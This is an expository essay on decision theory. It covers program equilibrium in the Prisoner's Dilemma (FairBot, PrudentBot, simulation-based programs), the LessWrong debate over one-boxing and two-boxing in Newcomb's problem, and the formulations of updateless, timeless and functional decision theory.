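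### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof about the opponent's behaviour. Their simplest program is FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = C: return C
    else: return D
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

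Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a proof that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. Mutual cooperation is consistent with this rule, but mutual defection seems to be as well, with neither program finding a proof.

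The notation □φ means "PA proves φ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ is true") only if it also proves φ. This is surprising, since one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, true or false.

The standard proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in PA, to "if L is provable, then φ". From a proof of L, PA could construct a proof of φ, so □L implies □φ. By assumption □φ implies φ, so □L implies φ. This is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. PA can also verify that it has proved L, which gives □L, so it proves φ.

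Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument for cooperation runs as follows, and PA can carry out every step:

1. From the code of the two programs, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
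5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both output C. The result depends on which move requires the proof. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same five steps would show that both defect.

The argument doesn't require the two FairBots to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and a wider class of programs like it, unlike CliqueBot, treat two opponents alike whenever PA proves that those opponents behave alike against everyone. A pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium, because a player could get more than 2 only by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates, which never happens.

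FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may also assume that PA is consistent. It needs this assumption because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA contains no false proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA alone cannot prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

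Barasz and colleagues answer an objection some readers may have, that it's unkind to exploit a program for being trusting. They describe a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but didn't, so it has technically "cooperated" in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody thinks she owes it anything in return. The reply works for opponents that, like CooperateBot, are defined so that their behaviour doesn't depend on predicting what she will do.

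No program, not even PrudentBot, is the best one to submit against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. A player's best submission therefore depends on what she expects the others to submit, as it does in ordinary games with several equilibria.

### Simulation without the infinite regress

Proof search takes a great deal of computation. A practical FairBot would check every proof up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues concede that this might take intractably long. An opponent such as a large neural network is much easier to run than to reason about, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

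Oesterheld had found a way to do this in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation either stops or starts one more, so with ε = 0.05 there are 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost one cooperates unconditionally and every layer above copies it, so both players get 2. DefectBot can exploit the program 5% of the time, but a player who submits DefectBot expects only 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, much less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

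With three players, this method may never end, because each program would have to simulate two others. With ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than her threat point. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. They suggest that such games could model interactions between language models, with prompts written by people as the programs.

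### The submitter's choice and the program's output

Tennenholtz writes that it would be irrational for a "player (programmer)" to deviate from the CliqueBot equilibrium, and he treats the two words as interchangeable. He analyses the rationality of the person who submits the code. She chooses the code before it runs, and the rules then bind her to it. As with the programmer in Newcomb's problem, CDT counts the effects of what she submits, so it also recommends that a player who expects to face CliqueBot submit CliqueBot.

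Suppose both players have submitted CliqueBot and the two copies are running. Neither output has any causal effect on the other. If one copy output D while the other still output C, its owner would get 3 instead of 2, so CDT's formula favours D when applied to the output alone. This doesn't contradict the equilibrium, which only requires that a player can't gain by changing her program's text, and changing the text also changes what the opponent reads. Neither player can change her program's output while the opponent still reads the old text. A two-boxer can therefore accept every theorem about program equilibrium and still hold that CliqueBot's output is the wrong act, just as Parfit could approve of becoming a threat-ignorer and condemn ignoring the threat.

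It is also hard to describe CliqueBot as choosing. It compares two strings, FairBot searches for a proof, and neither program contains the payoffs or weighs one move against the other. A program that did weigh the moves, by applying CDT to its own output, would return D because D dominates. FairBot would then find no proof of cooperation and also return D, so each player would get 1. A causal decision theorist who expects to face FairBot therefore has a good causal reason not to submit a program that applies CDT.

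Howard came close to considering the program's own choice when he imagined a fast program that always has time to calculate what a slow one will do, and then makes the same move. He observed that the slow program is effectively in Newcomb's problem, and concluded that it does best to cooperate. But when he gave the details, he described a programmer who has a listing of the fast program and writes the slow one accordingly, so the choice is again the submitter's.

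This case does allow a causal argument about the output itself, provided that the slow program cannot tell whether it is running for real or inside the fast program's calculation, and that it aims at its owner's payoff either way. Inside the calculation, outputting C makes the fast program cooperate, which gains the slow program's owner 2 points. In the real run, outputting C loses her 1 point. Cooperating therefore has the higher causal expected value if the chance of being inside the calculation is more than one in three. The argument doesn't apply to CliqueBot or FairBot, because they examine the opponent's code without running it.

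Binmore did not think that reading each other's code made cooperation rational. Barasz and colleagues report that his 1987 analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, quote a passage in which he warns players against assuming that opponents reason the way they do. A player who did so would risk ending up like the "unlucky" bridge expert, who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had also played correctly. Binmore wanted rational players to be able to exploit bad play. This requirement alone doesn't rule out cooperation, since PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with other PrudentBots.

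Binmore (2006) takes the same line in his later writing on human cooperation. In *Why do people cooperate?*, he asks what a game theorist can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma except seek the best reply to the other players' strategies. He also rejects the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions to one another, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and finds in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. He points out that any newspaper is full of stories of successful deceit. That is a fair objection to Gauthier's farmers, but not to programs that read each other's code. The demand for a best reply still applies in program games, but the answer depends on whether the player is choosing a move or a program. The best reply to a cooperative move is to defect, and the best reply to CliqueBot is to submit CliqueBot.

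## The objection that one cannot submit one program and run another

In the program games, a two-boxer can approve of submitting CliqueBot and still think that its output is the wrong act. Many one-boxers reply that these two verdicts make no sense together. A program that takes both boxes is a different program from one that takes only one, and the Predictor reads the program the agent has, so an agent cannot submit the one-boxing program for inspection and then run the two-boxing one. Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, debated this objection at length in 2010, several of them under pseudonyms.

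### What the two-boxer envies

The exchange goes back to Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), which holds that a rational person should never end up envying another person's mere choices. Rachel takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, while Irene takes only box B and leaves with $1,000,000. If the Predictor rewarded people born with a certain gene, Rachel could wish for the gene and still think she had chosen well. Yudkowsky also imagines a being who rewards people for listing their options in English and picking the last one alphabetically, but pays nothing to anyone who picks the same option for another reason. Rachel could fairly complain that this being rewards a quirk of reasoning. But the Predictor in Newcomb's problem pays anyone who takes only box B, however they reach that choice. Rachel could have made the same choice, so Yudkowsky thinks it odd for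 her to envy Irene while calling that choice unreasonable.

Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, replies that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like to have Irene's disposition, so that the Predictor fills box B, and then take both boxes anyway. That would give her $1,001,000, which is more than Irene gets. Besides Parfit's threat-ignorer, Chappell gives the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. People would be better off below the minimum, but this doesn't make poor reasoning rational.

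The demon is a weak example against Yudkowsky, who had already allowed that a strange enough being could reward a way of thinking. One commenter on Chappell's post pointed out that the decision theories popular on the site were meant for decision-determined problems, in which the world responds only to what an agent would do, not to why. Unlike the demon's test, Newcomb's problem is decision-determined.

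Chappell drew a more useful distinction a year earlier, in *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). A disposition is *desirable* if it has high expected value all things considered, and *rationality-enhancing* if it has high expected value through the later acts it tends to produce. The two can differ because other people may reward or harm someone just for having a disposition. Chappell suggests that an act inherits its rationality from a rule only if the rule is rationality-enhancing. Such a rule guides the agent more reliably than working out each case afresh, and more reliably than the same rule with any exception she could recognise. She should therefore expect to do worse whenever she departs from it. Chappell hesitated over rules that people adopt to guard against a bias they turn out not to have, and later added that his condition was not quite sufficient.

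By Chappell's test, a one-boxing program is desirable but not rationality-enhancing. The Predictor puts the million in the box because it has read the program, and the program then gives up $1,000 by taking only one box. A two-boxer would say the same. However, the Predictor reads the program only to find out what it will do, so one could equally describe the million as a reward for the act, paid in advance. The test credits an act only with what it causes, which one-boxers dispute, so the distinction clearly states the two-boxer's position but is not an independent argument for it.

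### The instruction would be in the code

A commenter called komponisto replied to Chappell that Rachel is wishing for something she cannot have. The argument can be put in six steps:

1. An agent acts only by executing instructions in its source code.
2. To take both boxes, it must execute an instruction that outputs BOTH.
3. The Predictor read the code before deciding whether to fill box B.
4. If the code led to that instruction, the Predictor would have seen this and left box B empty.
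5. So no agent takes both boxes and finds the million in box B.
6. So only dispositions are of interest, and not acts considered apart from them.

Komponisto wrote that the Predictor would have read the instruction if it were present. This is slightly too strong, because `compare_values` contains the line `return BOTH` and still takes one box with the usual prizes. The line matters only if the program will reach it on the input it receives.

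Here is a program that tries to be both kinds of chooser:

```
two_faced(input):
    if input == "What would you do?": return ONE
    if input == "Here are the boxes": return BOTH
```

A Predictor who only interviewed this program would get the answer ONE and fill box B, and the program would collect $1,001,000. A Predictor who reads the code sees the last line and leaves box B empty, so the program collects $1,000. Running a copy works just as well if the copy receives the input about the boxes. The program's answer to the question and its response to the boxes belong to a single policy, and only the response to the boxes affects the payoff, so it would be a mistake to call the first its disposition and the second its act. Similarly, someone might sincerely call herself a one-boxer for years and then take both boxes when she sees them. If the Predictor is good at predicting, this person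 will find $1,000 and learn that she was wrong about herself.

The argument is sound through step 5 if the program is deterministic and the Predictor reads all of it correctly. Komponisto grants, as an "abstract fact", that an agent would benefit from two-boxing given that the Predictor has forecast one-boxing. But step 6 doesn't follow. Steps 1 to 5 show that nobody collects $1,001,000, so Rachel has to give up the hope that Chappell described. She can still envy Irene's full box. She can say that Irene had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while she herself had a choice between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. This requires only that it make sense to ask what Irene would have received by taking both boxes, not that anyone ever combine a one-boxing disposition with two-boxing.

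Another commenter, FAWS, offered the analogy of someone who prefers red to blue and, more strongly, cubes to spheres. Given a choice between a red sphere and a blue cube, she takes the cube. It would then be nonsense to tell her that she ought to pick the red. The analogy works if the only options are one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. But two-boxers deny that the agent is choosing between these packages, because they think the box's contents are already in place and the agent chooses only the act.

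### Ought implies can

A commenter called utilitymonster asked what the impossibility was supposed to prove. Utilitymonster could find only one argument that leads from it to a conclusion about what to do:

1. It is impossible to have the one-boxing disposition and then two-box.
2. Ought implies can.
3. So it is false that someone with the one-boxing disposition ought to two-box.

The second premise is the familiar ethical principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But the argument applies equally to any other program. Someone with the two-boxing disposition cannot one-box, so it is false that they ought to. A one-boxer who relies on this argument can therefore no longer criticise Rachel.

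The argument also excuses agents who have nothing to do with predictors. Utilitymonster's example is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a program counts every dollar lost as two dollars and is offered a coin toss in which it wins $150 or loses $100. The program computes 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 and declines, although the bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25 on average. A deterministic program with this code cannot accept the bet, so by the same argument it is false that it ought to accept. In general, the argument implies that whenever an agent is disposed to do something and does it, it is false that the agent ought to have done anything else, which nobody on either side of the dispute believes.

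A commenter on *Can you control the past*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a similar point about outcomes. The essay discusses a deterministic AI that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It rules out the outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The commenter objects that only one of these is possible, because only one is consistent with the program already copied. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect Predictor rules out $1,001,000 and $0, and the text of `always_one` then rules out $1,000 as well. So anyone who compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 is comparing two programs, only one of which is running. If it is legitimate to ask what a different program would have received, it is hard to see why it should be illegitimate to ask what a different output would have received merely because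 that output is impossible.

Being more careful about the word "can" does not help the one-boxer excuse Irene while leaving Rachel open to criticism. *Mystery agency* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the general sense, a pianist can play the piano even with no piano around. The *practical* "can", which "ought" seems to imply, requires all the internal and external preconditions of the act to be in place, so that it is entirely up to the agent whether to do it. What a program can do in this practical sense depends on whether its own code counts as a precondition. If it does, no deterministic program can do anything except what it does, and every program escapes criticism, including Rachel. If it doesn't, which is roughly what Parfit held about people's desires and dispositions, then a one-boxing program can two-box after all, so the argument's first premise is false and Irene is not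 excused.

FAWS proposed a different repair. It allows that an agent with a bad disposition perhaps ought to have had a better one and acted on it. But it denies that an agent ought to have one disposition and do what only a different one would produce. With this repair, we can again criticise the loss-averse program. The repair also seems to count against two-boxers, if their advice is to be a one-boxer and take both boxes.

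Utilitymonster answered that two-boxers give no such advice. FAWS was using "disposition" to mean whatever the agent will actually do, leaving randomness aside. In that sense, two-boxers don't think an agent ought to have the disposition to one-box, because they think she ought to take both boxes. Some would say only that she ought to have made herself a one-boxer beforehand. Philosophers normally use the word more loosely, for a tendency that allows exceptions, and in that sense an agent can have the disposition and act against it.

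This is a fair account of what two-boxers believe, but it means they advise the programmer to submit a program that outputs ONE and then judge that the program ought to output BOTH. The advice and the judgment don't contradict each other, but no deterministic program can satisfy both, so a programmer who takes the two-boxers' advice knows for certain that they will find fault with the result. This seems to me the real force of the objection, and it counts against the two-boxers' view.

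### Better programs and imagined miracles

Komponisto replied to the loss-aversion example that "ought" can apply to dispositions or to acts, and that one mustn't switch between them. The difference is usually harmless, because a disposition usually affects what happens only through the acts it produces. If John's disposition leads him to a bad act, we can say that he ought to do something else and mean that he should have a different disposition. This covers the loss-averse program, because a program that accepted the bet would earn more. In Newcomb's problem, however, the disposition also affects the outcome directly, through the Predictor. If John already has the best possible disposition, komponisto saw nothing that he ought to do differently. Komponisto called the sense of "ought" that applies to acts "entirely uninteresting", because in that sense people ought to do something that the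 problem stipulates to be impossible. Anyone who still cares about that sense may have forgotten that an agent's algorithm completely determines its acts.

This reply distinguishes Irene from Rachel and the loss-averse program by asking whether a better program exists, instead of whether this program could have done otherwise. But Utilitymonster noticed that the same difficulty applies to choosing programs, because an agent can't use its algorithm to switch to another unless the original algorithm told it to. If impossibility makes it pointless to say that Irene ought to take both boxes, it should be just as pointless to say that a loss-averse program ought to have been a different program. Komponisto needs an argument against the conclusion that every agent should keep its original algorithm, and a two-boxer can apply the same argument to acts.

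I think utilitymonster was right about this. Komponisto gives people who build agents a good reason to ask about programs, but doesn't show that asking about acts is confused.

Utilitymonster allowed that the impossibility could be one premise in an argument that also included a different decision theory. Another commenter had suggested one that keeps CDT's formula but changes the account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this account, if she took one box, she would probably have had a one-boxing disposition all along, and if she took both, a two-boxing one. Suppose each of these has a probability of 99%, and the Predictor always reads the disposition correctly. The remaining 1% covers glitches and spasms, in which the act has nothing to do with the earlier disposition. The probability that box B would be full is then 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing,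 so q no longer cancels, and one-boxing is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. The same commenter reported that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called something like this "counterfactual decision theory" in 2002. The theory recommends one-boxing only because of an assumption about what else would have been different, and two-boxers reject that assumption.

Carl Shulman, another participant, explained a rule that two-boxers could put in its place. The agent imagines that an unanticipated local miracle causes her to take one box, then imagines instead that one causes her to take both, and she does the act whose miracle would be better news. Shulman argued that this principle is coherent even though such miracles do not occur, so two-boxers who follow it are not irrational by their own standards.

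The idea of a local miracle comes from Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently, we leave the past as it was until shortly before the act, suppose that the laws of nature fail briefly at that point, and let events continue from there. Lewis used the idea to defend free will. He argued that someone who kept his hand down was still able to raise it, although if he had raised it, a law would have failed shortly beforehand. He wasn't able to raise it faster than light, because that act would itself have broken a law. By this standard, `always_one` was able to output BOTH.

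Shulman added that other principles, with different miracles, are coherent too. The table gives the payoffs for miracles in two places, assuming a perfect Predictor.

| Where the miracle happens | It produces ONE | It produces BOTH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the output, after a forecast of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| In the output, after a forecast of two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |
| In the program's text, before the Predictor reads it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

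If a miracle changed only the program's output, box B would stay as it was, so BOTH would be better by $1,000 whatever the forecast. If a miracle changed the program's text, the Predictor would read something different, and ONE would be better by $999,000. Neither miracle happens to a program that runs as written. The objection that the two-boxer is imagining something impossible therefore applies to the one-boxer too, and the remaining question is which of the two impossible changes one ought to imagine.

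Shulman also remarked that arguments between decision theories only make sense for humans, because we don't cleanly implement any of them. A person who has always favoured two boxes may be persuaded by the fact that people who follow another rule regularly get rich. A program that exactly implements CDT would receive the same information and keep computing the same formula. Utilitymonster agreed with all of this. A choice can be coherent without being correct, however, and Shulman didn't claim that the two-boxer's choice of miracle was correct.

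### Faults and coin tosses

Komponisto's step 5 assumes that the machine faithfully carries out the code, which real machines don't always do. Chappell relied on this possibility in a later comment, where he imagined a predictor that can see everything about a person's brain that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires would capture, but can't see the remaining noise. He compared the noise to firmware that runs its program slightly unreliably. A person with a one-boxing disposition might then have an unforeseeable change of heart in front of the boxes and take both. She would do better than anyone else, and Chappell thought her choice would be more rational. He admitted that nobody could plan to win this way, because planning to take both boxes would itself be a two-boxing disposition.

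To put numbers on it, suppose that a hardware fault flips the program's output 1% of the time. The Predictor either reads only the code or also foresees each fault:

| Program submitted | Predictor reads only the code | Predictor also foresees faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs ONE | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Outputs BOTH | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 |

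When the Predictor reads only the code, a one-boxing program occasionally gets the $1,001,000 that komponisto called impossible, because a hardware fault makes it take both boxes. Step 5 therefore holds only if the Predictor foresees everything that affects the output, including the hardware. With faults in 1% of runs, the program's owner gains $10 on average if the Predictor reads only the code. If the Predictor also foresees the faults, she loses $9,990 on average, because the box that would have been full is empty in those runs.

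It is doubtful whether the fortunate machine has chosen anything. FAWS objected that a random glitch is not a choice. Chappell answered that the result could still be the agent's own choice if the glitch comes early enough for her usual responses to reasons to operate afterwards. A fault that flips the output after the calculation has finished clearly fails this test, but one that corrupts the input to `compare_values` might pass it. Suppose the fault changes the input value for the small prize to $1,000,000. With p = 0.99, the program then correctly calculates that two-boxing is worth $1,010,000 and one-boxing $990,000, and it returns BOTH. If box B is full, the program has made a profitable choice for a bad reason.

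For Chappell's case to work fully, the fault would have to occur after the Predictor has finished reading the one-boxing program, and turn it into one that applies CDT. This is possible, and the Predictor would then have read one program while the machine ran another. A two-boxer would approve of both the reasoning and the act. But the change would be accidental, so the case doesn't show what an agent with working hardware should do.

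FAWS also calculated when a person should regret such a lapse. Suppose that she lapses with probability P and that box B is empty with the same probability. The lapse gains her $1,000, but the chance of an empty box has cost her P × $1,000,000 on average. If P is more than 0.1%, she does worse than someone who is certain to get $1,000,000.

Tossing a coin is a more deliberate way to be unpredictable. One commenter on Chappell's post questioned why everyone was assuming determinism, since the scenario seems to fail if the agent tosses a coin and the Predictor can't foresee the result. A reader raised a similar objection based on quantum mechanics to Aaronson, who replies in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* that Newcomb's paradox would still arise if the Predictor knew the quantum state of the agent's brain, because the Predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities of the agent's choices.

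If the Predictor fills box B with the same probability as the program takes one box, randomising gains nothing. Each percentage point of probability that the program moves from one-boxing to two-boxing costs $10,000 and gains $10 in expectation. A program that one-boxes 99% of the time expects $990,010, the same as the one-boxing program whose faults the Predictor foresaw. The two cases agree because the expected total is $1,000,000 times the probability that box B is full, plus $1,000 times the probability that the agent takes both boxes. This sum doesn't depend on whether box B is empty on the same occasions that the agent takes both.

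Tossing a coin can help against a cruder predictor. If the Predictor fills box B whenever a program is more likely than not to take one box, a program that one-boxes 51% of the time will always have the million in box B, for an expected payoff of $1,000,490. FAWS mentioned aiming for just over a half for this reason. The programmer still runs the program she submitted, and the Predictor fills the box after reading the line that tosses the coin. She has found a better program to submit, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer would both tell her to submit it.

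### Moving the decision to before the scan

Another response to the dispute is that an agent who faces a perfect Predictor makes her decision before the Predictor scans her, not when she sees the boxes, as both sides assume. She may have made it when she last thought about Newcomb's problem or something like it, and at the boxes she only carries it out. More generally, on this proposal, once an agent passes a point after which all her acts are fixed, she has no more decisions to make, and we should treat her as part of the environment. Ordinary causal reasoning then applies before the scan, where it favours becoming a one-boxer, and no decision remains to dispute afterwards.

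Three variants in which the agent writes a program are supposed to support this. In the simplest, a familiar one, a human reads the code before filling the boxes, and everyone submits a program that takes one box. In a longer game with many rounds, the reader fills the boxes according to the code in some rounds and at random in others, and an input indicates which kind of round the program is in. Everyone submits a program that one-boxes in the predicted rounds and two-boxes in the random ones. In the last variant, a virus has disabled the computers, so the programmer has to press the buttons her code would have chosen herself, and she has to start again if she ever departs from the code. Everyone tells her to follow it.

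One-boxers and two-boxers agree about all three variants, but they had always agreed about which program to submit. The keyboard variant puts a person in front of the boxes, but it penalizes her for departing from her code, which removes the temptation that made Newcomb's problem hard. Suppose instead that she may press any button and keep the money. If the reader has studied only her code, she should submit a one-boxing program and then press the button for both boxes, as both sides agree. If the reader has also predicted whether she will follow her code, she faces Newcomb's problem again, and the two sides disagree as before.

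In a story with the same structure, the Predictor's scanner captures what the agent would do on her own but not the effect of anyone she might consult. She telephones a one-boxer and a two-boxer and promises to do whatever they agree on. Both tell her to take both boxes, because the forecast took no account of their advice. If she would have taken one box on her own, she collects $1,001,000. So an agent can sometimes show the Predictor one program and run another, but only if she has access to something that affects her act and that the Predictor didn't examine. The standard problem stipulates that she has no such access, and one-boxers and two-boxers agree about versions in which she does.

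The general rule conflicts with its own defence of studying only perfect prediction. That defence is that the Predictor's accuracy can come as close to 100% as we like without changing the nature of the problem, but under the rule, the last step to 100% does change it. If the scan leaves even a 0.1% chance that the agent will do something else, her acts are not all fixed, so she still has a decision to make in front of the boxes, and by causal reasoning she should take both.

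The rule also excludes far too many decisions. A deterministic program's code and inputs fix its output whether or not anyone predicts it, so under the rule the loss-averse program never decided to turn down its bet. If the whole world is deterministic, a Predictor could in principle have worked out the agent's act from the state of the universe a billion years ago. Her acts were already fixed then, so by the same rule she didn't decide anything before the scan either. This is the same overreach that utilitymonster found in the argument from "ought implies can".

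One could instead define a decision as any deliberation that causes an act, determined or not. There would then again be a decision before the scan, but there would also be one in front of the boxes. This is because `compare_values` calculates two expected values before it returns anything, and its output depends on the result.

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code before it faces the boxes may still end up taking both. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself at 7 p.m. It installs a rule to take one box whenever the Predictor will read its code after 7 p.m., because the new code will cause that Predictor to fill box B. For a Predictor who read its code earlier in the day, it keeps its old rule of taking both boxes, since nothing it writes now can affect what is in box B. If that Predictor foresaw the rewriting, box B is empty and the program collects $1,000.

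On this proposal, Irene made no choice in front of the boxes, so neither the two-boxer's verdict that she acted irrationally nor the one-boxer's verdict that she acted well applies. The proposal keeps the advice to become a one-boxer beforehand, which causal decision theorists already gave, and defends it by causal reasoning. It therefore does not concede the dispute to the one-boxers. If anything, it adopts the two-boxer's theory but does not apply it after the scan. It is of little use to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already on the table, because she still has to decide how many to take.

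## The decision procedure as a variable in the agent's model of the world

The argument on LessWrong gave one-boxers a sound observation but no decision theory for turning it into advice to an agent facing the boxes. Other users had been working on a theory that needs no miracle in the program's output or its text. The idea was to keep the program fixed and imagine that the function it computes has a different value. Every computation of that function then changes too, including the one behind the Predictor's forecast.

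### What follows if S returns Y?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can access its own source code S and a string X recording all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. Saying that it should run S doesn't answer the question of what S should be.

Dai proposed comparing what follows if S returns Y on input X with what follows if it returns something else. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and what it does next may change as a result. Dai called these the *computational consequences* of Y. Another program might call S′, which was written separately but always returns the same output as S. The choice of Y also determines what that program receives, and Dai called these effects *logical consequences*. Y can have logical consequences even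 if S′ isn't equivalent to S, for example if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

To apply this to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If the Predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent, the relevant part of the universe fits in a few lines:

```
world():
    forecast = S("boxes")
    if forecast == ONE: box_b = 1000000
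    else: box_b = 0
    choice = S("boxes")
    if choice == ONE: return box_b
    else: return box_b + 1000
```

Both calls give S the same input, so a deterministic S returns the same output each time. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it returns ONE and $1,000 if it returns BOTH. CDT's calculation in effect changes the second call's output but not the first's, which no choice of S can do. If the Predictor had rewritten the program in another language, the first line would call S′ instead, and the payoffs would be the same. `compare_values` and `one_test` are such a pair.

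Dai's full rule allows for uncertainty about how the programs will run. For each possible output Y, the algorithm assigns a probability P_Y(E) to each way E that the programs it cares about might run. With U(E) as the value of E, it chooses the Y with the highest total:

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai assumed without describing how it works. He listed reasoning about uncertain mathematical facts as an open problem. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Later versions of UDT choose a whole policy at once.

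### A node for the answer to a sum

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) put a similar idea into causal diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and two variables that do not affect each other should be independent once we know all their common causes. Yudkowsky noticed that computations break this rule. Suppose two calculators in different cities are about to add 6288 and 1048. Someone could know the complete physical state of both calculators and still not know what they will display, because she hasn't done the sum. If she then saw 7336 on one display, she would expect to see it on the other. The displays are still correlated for her, although she knows everything physical that could explain the correlation.

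Yudkowsky's solution was to add a node for the answer to the sum, with an arrow to each display. Uncertainty about this node is uncertainty about arithmetic, not about the calculators. He called diagrams with such nodes *timeless decision diagrams*. In Newcomb's problem, the added node stands for the output of the agent's own decision computation, with arrows to her act and to the Predictor's forecast. The agent chooses as though she were setting the value of this node. The diagram has no arrow from her act back to the forecast, so the theory doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time.

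### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares later named the theory functional decision theory (FDT), and called the relation between a function and the processes that compute it *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators working out the same sum both depend subjunctively on it, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the other had been green. When an FDT agent imagines its decision function giving a different output, it imagines everything that depends on that output changing too, but ignores coincidences like the matching colours. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes implementations of the same function as agreeing for logical rather than causal reasons.

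The formula closely resembles the one for CDT:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

As before, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. The expression in quotation marks names a node in her model that stands for the output of this same calculation. Her model must contain the node, but she doesn't need to know its value, so the definition isn't circular. A program can contain an accurate description of itself, as Howard showed with his 37-line BASIC program.

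FDT's graph, unlike CDT's, also has to record how the values of functions affect other things. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT's formula with an operator, *true*, which would take a mathematical sentence and return the probabilities the agent ought to use if that sentence were true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They did not know how to define this operator, so they assumed that someone supplies the graph and reused Pearl's *do* operator.

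For Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate Predictor, the graph has arrows from the function's output to the act and to the forecast, from the forecast to box B, and from the act and box B to the payoff. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Set the output node to ONE.
2. Follow the arrows. The agent takes one box, and box B is full with probability 0.99.
3. Calculate the payoff: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
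4. Set the output node to BOTH instead. The agent takes both boxes, and box B is full with probability 0.01.
5. Calculate the payoff: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
6. Return ONE, because $990,000 is more than $11,000.

A CDT agent can have the same probabilities, but she sets the node for her physical act, and no arrow runs from that node to box B. EDT gets the same two totals as FDT by treating the act as evidence.

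An agent who follows FDT can foresee that she will take one box, so she is already 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that she should therefore take both boxes by arguing that she doesn't keep this belief fixed when she evaluates two-boxing. She imagines that her decision function returns BOTH, in which case the Predictor would probably have left box B empty. They compare such hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which she can use to choose without having to believe them.

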